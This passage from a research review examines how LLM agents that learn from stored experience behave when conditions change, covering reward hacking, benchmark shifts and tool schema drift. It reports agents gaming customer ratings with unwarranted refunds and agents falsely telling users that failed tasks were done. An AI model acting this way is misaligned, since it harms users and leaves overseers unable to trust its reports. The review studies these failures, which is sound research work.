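An agent can also learn a lesson that raises its score without helping the user. Researchers call this reward hacking: the agent scores higher without doing what the score was meant to encourage. For example, if customers rate a service agent highly whenever they get a refund, the agent may learn to offer refunds to people who didn't ask for one.

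Shao and colleagues observed this in a simulation with Qwen2.5-72B. The agent behaved consistently for the first 50 rounds. The agent then granted a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and stored the experience. By round 60, it had suddenly become much less safe on the test requests. They used only ten test requests, but the case shows how a single well-rated mistake could change an agent's behaviour.

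The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a made-up history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had worked before, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded the same way to a user who had been shot. On average, the seven models tested gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time, compared with zero when they had no memory. Telling them to treat the memories as references reduced the rate to 51.4%. These figures measure how readily models follow a misleading memory, not how often agents develop one, because the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcuts tempting.

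Two later papers describe the same problem. *ANCHOR* (2026) attributes it to agents reusing whatever accompanied success or user satisfaction in the past. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports cases of reward hacking that arose as agents learned from experience, and points out that people can look for reward-hacking lessons in the memory because it is written in plain text.

Reward hacking can become less common as agents improve themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrote the software around their model, and the highest-scoring versions were developed further. On 38 separate tests of writing fast code for processors, the original agent hacked its reward 55% of the time, a later version 39%, and a still later one 32%. A version designed by people also did so 39% of the time. These agents changed their software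 rather than accumulating lessons, and the experiment doesn't show which changes reduced the hacking.

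## Does learning from failure make agents more robust when conditions change?

Past experience usually helps an agent with new tasks that resemble old ones. It helps much less when the new tasks involve unfamiliar applications, and it can do serious harm when a tool changes without warning. Few experiments isolate the effect of learning from failure, because most of the tested agents learned from successes, expert runs or a mixture.

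"More robust" can mean two things. Suppose an agent scores $M$ with memory and $B$ without it. The benefit of memory on familiar and changed tasks is

$$\Delta_{\text{familiar}} = M_{\text{familiar}} - B_{\text{familiar}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{changed}} = M_{\text{changed}} - B_{\text{changed}}$$

If $\Delta_{\text{changed}}$ is above zero, memory helps under the new conditions. If it is also much smaller than $\Delta_{\text{familiar}}$, much of what the agent learned applied only to the familiar conditions. In that case, the agent with memory still scores higher after the change than the agent without it, but it loses more points than the agent without memory does.

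### New rooms, familiar chores

The mildest kind of shift is a new instance of a known task, such as washing an apple in a kitchen the agent hasn't seen. ALFWorld's "unseen" test is an example, since the rooms are new but the agent has practised all six kinds of chore in training.

Ferraz and colleagues argue that this makes it a weak test of generalisation. With ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 94.1% of the unseen tasks, while a scripted expert solved 89.6%. The new rooms may also be no harder than the familiar ones. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, an agent without memory solved 94.4% of tasks in familiar rooms and 94.3% in new ones. With WikiTrace, which links each lesson to the run it came from, the agent solved 98.7% and 98.8% respectively.

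Memory also tends to help more when the tasks in a benchmark resemble one another. Wei and colleagues found that task similarity within a benchmark correlated with the improvement from their agent, ReMem, at 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ALFWorld had some of the larger gains, while competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions had smaller ones. These correlations are rough because they cover only about ten benchmarks, but they suggest that a large gain in ALFWorld partly reflects how repetitive its tasks are.

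Some tests use a different benchmark in the same field. For example, Shen and colleagues report that CoMem's warnings generalise to other sets of mathematics, programming and multi-step questions, the three kinds of problem it learned from.

### New kinds of task

The experiment by Ferraz and colleagues described earlier is a harder test because it holds back whole kinds of task from training. They trained models to put an object somewhere, to clean an object before putting it somewhere, and to examine an object under a lamp, then tested them on heating an object, cooling an object, and moving two objects. In ScienceWorld, they trained on 17 kinds of task, such as boiling a substance or using a thermometer, and tested on 13 others, including genetics and electrical conductivity.

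They compared ordinary training with ExpRAG-LoRA, in which the model has two retrieved runs in its context during both training and testing. The table gives the full results for Ministral 3-8B, the model discussed earlier.

| Training on familiar kinds | Retrieved runs in the test | ALFWorld, familiar kinds | ALFWorld, new kinds | ScienceWorld, familiar kinds | ScienceWorld, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
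| None | Yes | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| Ordinary | No | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 97.3 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| With retrieved runs | Yes | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |

The ordinarily trained model's success on new chores rose by 32.8 points when it was given retrieved runs during the test, and training it to use them added another 21.3 points.

The other three models also did better in ALFWorld with ExpRAG-LoRA, succeeding on between 73.8% and 91.8% of new chores, compared with between 1.6% and 23.0% with ordinary training. In ScienceWorld, ExpRAG-LoRA helped two of them but not Gemma 3-4B, which solved about 6% of the new kinds of task with either method.

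The agent could retrieve expert runs of the new kinds of task. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to follow examples of unfamiliar tasks, but not that it can work out such tasks from its own experience.

Ferraz and colleagues then changed which runs the trained agent could retrieve. These results are averages over three rounds of testing, so the first row differs slightly from the table above.

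| Runs available to the ExpRAG-LoRA agent | ALFWorld, new kinds | ScienceWorld, new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All expert runs of the new kinds | 91.8 | 47.9 |
| Five expert runs of each new kind | 83.6 | 54.7 |
| A larger model's runs of the new kinds | 90.2 | 38.0 |
| Expert runs of familiar kinds only | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| None | 30.6 | 3.1 |
| First attempts at the test tasks | 60.7 | 4.7 |
| First attempts and all expert runs of the new kinds | 93.4 | 29.7 |

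In ALFWorld, 15 relevant expert runs gave most of the benefit of 1,805. But training a model to rely on retrieved runs, as ExpRAG-LoRA does, can make it less robust when it has none to retrieve. Without them, ExpRAG-LoRA and ordinary training gave almost the same result in ALFWorld, 30.6% and 31.1%. In ScienceWorld, the ExpRAG-LoRA agent solved only 3.1% of tasks, compared with 14.6% for the model with ordinary training.

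### Learning from failed first attempts

The first attempts in the table test learning from failure more directly. Ferraz and colleagues stored one attempt at each test task, made without memory, and let the agent retrieve these attempts when it tried the same tasks again. All 61 first attempts in ALFWorld had failed, yet the agent's success rate when it could retrieve them was 60.7%, twice its rate with no stored attempts. The agent received the failed attempts labelled as unsuccessful, without any written reflections.

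Only the agent trained to use retrieved runs benefited. When given the same failed runs, the model with ordinary training stayed at 31.1% and the untrained model stayed at zero. This fits the earlier point that a model with frozen weights may be unable to use notes about its failures unless its training included something similar.

The result is weak evidence about transfer because the agent was retrying the same tasks. A failed attempt to heat an egg could show where the egg and the microwave are, which would help with that task but not in another house. The failures also seem to have come from a weaker agent. The trained model could solve about 30% of these tasks with no memory, so a complete set of 61 failures must have come from the model before training.

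The ScienceWorld results were much worse. Two of the 64 first attempts had succeeded, and access to these attempts raised the success rate only from 3.1% to 4.7%, a difference of about one task. Adding them to the expert runs reduced success from 47.9% to 29.7%. One likely reason is that the agent retrieves only two runs at a time, and a first attempt at the same task matches the new request exactly, so it would replace an expert run. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that ScienceWorld's training runs were also less varied, so the model had less chance to learn how to use poor ones.

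Even in ALFWorld, the failed runs didn't always help the agent. When it could retrieve only five expert runs of each new kind of chore, adding the first attempts lowered its success rate from 83.6% to 70.5%.

### New applications

AppWorld's challenge set tests a larger change because it uses unfamiliar apps. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee et al.) reports results for familiar and unfamiliar apps separately, and also divides its Minecraft crafting tasks into seen and unseen. Each score in the table is an average over three trials.

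| Memory | Crafting, seen | Crafting, unseen | AppWorld, familiar apps | AppWorld, unfamiliar apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 56.3 | 75.4 | 72.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 76.3 | 57.3 | 79.3 | 73.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 84.7 | 61.3 | 80.8 | 70.7 |
| ExpeL | 74.0 | 51.0 | 80.5 | 70.0 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without links | 88.7 | 73.0 | 86.8 | 73.7 |
| WikiTrace | 93.3 | 81.3 | 89.5 | 75.8 |

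On familiar apps, the three earlier memory methods raised the score by 3.9 to 5.4 points. On unfamiliar apps, their effect ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.7. The standard deviations across trials were about 2 to 4 points, so the losses could be due to chance, and it is safer to conclude that lessons about one set of apps helped little with another. This makes sense if many of the lessons concern details such as the date format that one API accepts.

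WikiTrace made the agent more robust in the sense of scoring higher on unfamiliar apps, but not in the sense of losing less when the apps changed. It had the highest score on both familiar and unfamiliar apps, but its advantage over no memory fell from 14.1 points on familiar apps to 3.1 on unfamiliar ones. The agent's score dropped 13.7 points between familiar and unfamiliar apps with WikiTrace, and only 2.7 without memory.

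In the crafting tasks, WikiTrace raised the agent's score by 25.0 points on unseen tasks and 21.0 on seen ones, even though the unseen tasks were harder for the agent without memory. The crafting results varied more between trials, so the two gains may not really differ. Perhaps lessons transfer better in crafting because the agent uses the same commands whatever it is making, while each app has its own API.

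These scores don't show what failures contributed either, because the only methods that used failed runs, ReasoningBank and WikiTrace, also used successful ones. ReasoningBank did slightly better than the other two earlier methods on familiar apps, but that could have many causes.

### Does it matter whether hard tasks come first?

An agent that learns as it works may start with easy tasks and face harder ones later, or the reverse. Wei and colleagues tested both orders, apparently with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The baseline agent solved 50% of ALFWorld tasks and 32% of ScienceWorld tasks. The table shows success rates for three kinds of memory.

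| Memory | ALFWorld, easy first | ALFWorld, hard first | ScienceWorld, easy first | ScienceWorld, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent runs | 66 | 72 | 48 | 47 |
| Similar runs | 77 | 87 | 37 | 51 |
| ReMem | 91 | 94 | 63 | 68 |

Starting with hard tasks gave better results in five of the six comparisons. Wei and colleagues suggest that successful experience from hard tasks transfers more easily. A hard task may include the steps of several easy ones.

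But each figure combines scores on the easy and hard tasks, so an agent could score well overall by doing better on easy tasks at the end of the sequence, without getting any better at hard ones. Scores on the hard tasks alone, with and without earlier practice on easy ones, would be more useful. The comparison also includes no measure of chance variation, which matters for small differences such as ReMem's 3 points in ALFWorld.

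### What happens when an agent stores every failure?

Wei and colleagues separately tested agents that stored both failed and successful runs without filtering them. The table compares the results with those from their main test.

| Memory and model | ALFWorld, main test | ALFWorld, failures included | ScienceWorld, main test | ScienceWorld, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74 | 76 | 46 | 27 |
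| Similar runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 25 | 53 | 51 |
| ReMem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92 | 92 | 62 | 69 |
| ReMem, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 57 | 58 | 50 |

Including failures lowered simple retrieval's scores by 34 and 19 points in two of the four cases and made little difference in the other two. Wei and colleagues conclude that ReMem stays robust because it refines its memory. That is a fair conclusion for Claude, but ReMem still lost 8 to 9 points with Gemini. Some other methods barely changed. With Claude, the general-purpose memory system Mem0 went from 51% to 49% in ALFWorld and from 37% to 36% in ScienceWorld.

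Like the results from Ferraz and colleagues, these suggest that raw failures help only if the model can use them well.

### When a tool changes without warning

A harder kind of shift occurs when a tool's interface or rules change between tasks, so that a correct lesson becomes wrong. Du calls such interface changes schema drift and warns that an agent that can't handle them will accumulate invalid records. Researchers have run few tests of this, and the most detailed one concerns old successes, not lessons from failure.

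Agents perform worse when their tools change, even if they have no old memories. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) simulated realistic changes to 123 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. On the changed servers, GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%, and both models made many more planning and reasoning errors.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent's own experience adds to this problem. They built a simple calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar lists invitees in a field called "attendees", and the other calls it "guests".

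The agent first completed a task successfully on one version. It then did a similar task either on the same version, where its experience still applied, or on the other version, where it was out of date. A third group of agents did only the final task. The services gave no sign of failure. For example, if an agent sent "attendees" to a calendar that expected "guests", the calendar accepted the call, ignored the field, and saved an event with no participants.

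The agents could always search the current documentation, which was complete in some tests. In others it gave the range of a number but not its meaning, so an agent could read that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is highest. The table shows success rates on the final task, pooled over six models, most of them small or fast.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
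|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100 | 100 | 26–49 |
| Incomplete | 63 | 100 | 23 |

With incomplete documentation, experience was worth 37 points before the change and cost 40 points after it.

Agents with experience did so badly because they stopped checking which fields the tool currently accepted. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before its first write. Agents with experience, valid or not, searched it in at most 6% of runs. Many copied their old call even when the tool definition in their context included the new field name. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition lacked a field but still used that field because the tool had accepted it before.

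The more tasks the agent had done before the change, the less often it succeeded afterward. With complete documentation, its success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten.

Xu, Yin and colleagues also tested other ways of storing the experience, using tasks that required the agent to remember something from earlier. When the earlier task stayed in the conversation, success was 53 points lower with out-of-date experience than with valid experience. The gap was 20 to 30 points when the agent relied on notes or a reusable script. Between 60% and 73% of the agents' memory files contained the old field or value.

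An agent can't learn from a failure it doesn't notice. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. If an agent like this judged its own runs and stored the ones it considered successful, it would probably store these failures as further evidence that the old call works.

### Getting the agent to check

Xu, Yin and colleagues then tried to make agents with out-of-date experience notice the change. The table shows the success rate after each addition to the final task. For two of the additions, they reported results only from tests with complete documentation.

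| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 23 |
| A version number and a notice of the update | 50 | |
| A standing instruction to read the documentation | 29 | |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99 | 25 |
| An instruction to check the saved result | 91 | 69 |

The standing instruction seems to have failed because the agents treated it as already completed. They followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but 4% of the final ones. Putting the instruction next to the request made every agent search the documentation, but this didn't help when the documentation didn't contain the answer.

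Checking the saved result worked in both settings because it exposed failures that were otherwise hidden. Agents recovered in 94 of the 97 runs in which they used the old call and then looked at the result. But they needed more model calls, making 6.5 per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 when their experience was valid. An alternative that required fewer calls was to have the service return the saved item after every write, which led to 79% success at 4.6 calls per task.

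Du recommends that agents track the version of each tool in their records and validate stored calls against the current interface, and says that developers rarely do either. The results above suggest that a version label alone isn't enough, because the agents mostly ignored it. Software that checks each call against the tool's definition would catch calls that still use the removed "attendees" field. But it would miss a reversed priority scale, because the definition stays the same.

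This study used small, artificial services with one change at a time, and ran all six models in the same basic agent loop. In the tests with incomplete documentation, the user had also stated the rule in the earlier task, so the agents hadn't learned it by trial and error. Agents in commercial products may check their work more often, as Qwen3.8-Flash did. It read back its result after every write and nearly always recovered.

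### Other tests of old experience

A few other studies also suggest that stored experience can hurt agents when conditions change. In ProEvolve, described by Xu, Yin and colleagues, agents received runs or summaries from earlier versions of an environment. The agents made fewer tool calls, but their success rate didn't rise, and in several settings it fell. In SKILL.nb, agents with stored routines for websites lost 11 to 14 points when the interface changed. However, Xu, Yin and colleagues report that adding reflection, planning or memory modules reduced the drop in performance on *MCPEvol-Bench*.

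In *CRAFT* (2026), a robot agent's rules changed without notice. In situations it had met before, the agent relied on memories from before the change and scored 0.298, slightly below the 0.317 of a simpler memory that looks up the nearest past cases. In new situations, where no old memory applied, it scored 0.167 higher than the simpler memory when both could also ask questions. A later analysis didn't support blaming old memories for all the errors after the change, so there were probably other causes.

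The amount of change matters too. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) tested agents navigating a simulated world. An agent that remembered places and planned its route did much better than one that only followed smells, as long as the changes and uncertainty weren't too large.

None of these tests measures what happens when a lesson from a failure becomes outdated, and the effects could be quite different from those of an outdated lesson from a success. An agent that learned from a success to use the "attendees" field will keep using it. If that lesson becomes outdated, the agent may cause visible damage, but it will get evidence that the lesson is wrong if it checks the result. An agent that learned to avoid the booking API because it rejects valid dates will get no evidence that someone has fixed it, as with the repaired tool in the two-tool example, and may keep using a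 slower method for months.

### What would a fair test need?

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent that learns from failed bookings copes better when the booking system changes its date format. They would let the agent work with the old format and store its lessons, then change the format and test it on new bookings. To interpret the result, they would need to compare the agent with several other versions of it.

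| Version to compare | What the comparison separates out |
|---|---|
| No memory | The effect of memory as a whole |
| No memory, run a second time | Results that change by chance |
| No memory, with the same number of attempts | The benefit of extra tries |
| Stored runs without reflections or lessons | The benefit of the records themselves |
| Lessons from successes only | What the failures add |

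A method's gain can look much smaller when it is compared with retrieving stored runs instead of with a basic agent. In Wei and colleagues' main test, ReMem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 78% of tasks on average across four environments, 54 percentage points more than the basic agent. But an agent that only retrieved similar stored runs reached 63%, so ReMem's extra steps added 15 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReMem beat the basic agent by 23 points but retrieval by only 4. With both models, three methods that store routines or distilled strategies did worse than retrieving stored runs.

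A rerun is just as important when the agent already does well, because researchers could otherwise mistake chance failures, like those in the WikiTrace study's reruns, for failures caused by the new conditions.

Experiments should also let the agent collect its own experience, because tidy, hand-written histories can hide most of the harm. Xu, Yin and colleagues replaced the record of the agent's earlier task with one they had written themselves, in which the agent made the correct call and then checked the result. Because agents copied the check along with the call, they succeeded 88% of the time after the change, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves. When the written history left out the check, agents succeeded 58% of the time.

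Researchers should test every version of the agent before and after conditions change, since a single score can't show how much of the benefit of learning from failure survived. They should also count wrong results that the agent reports as successes, because a booking that fails with an error usually harms a user less than a meeting that the agent says is booked but nobody else knows about.

None of these studies makes all the comparisons in the table. Lee and colleagues included a rerun but no version that stored only raw runs. Wei and colleagues tested raw runs, but their main results include no rerun. Ferraz and colleagues tested an agent on failed runs, but only on the tasks that had produced them. Xu, Yin and colleagues isolated the effect of a change but started from successes.

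A fair test also needs more tasks than most of these studies used. If two versions of an agent each succeed about 73% of the time on $n$ separate tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27}{n}}$$

For a 3-point difference to be twice its standard error, $n$ has to be about 1,750. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this number, as does running each task several times. But with the 61 new chores in the ALFWorld test, only a very large effect would be clear from a single run.
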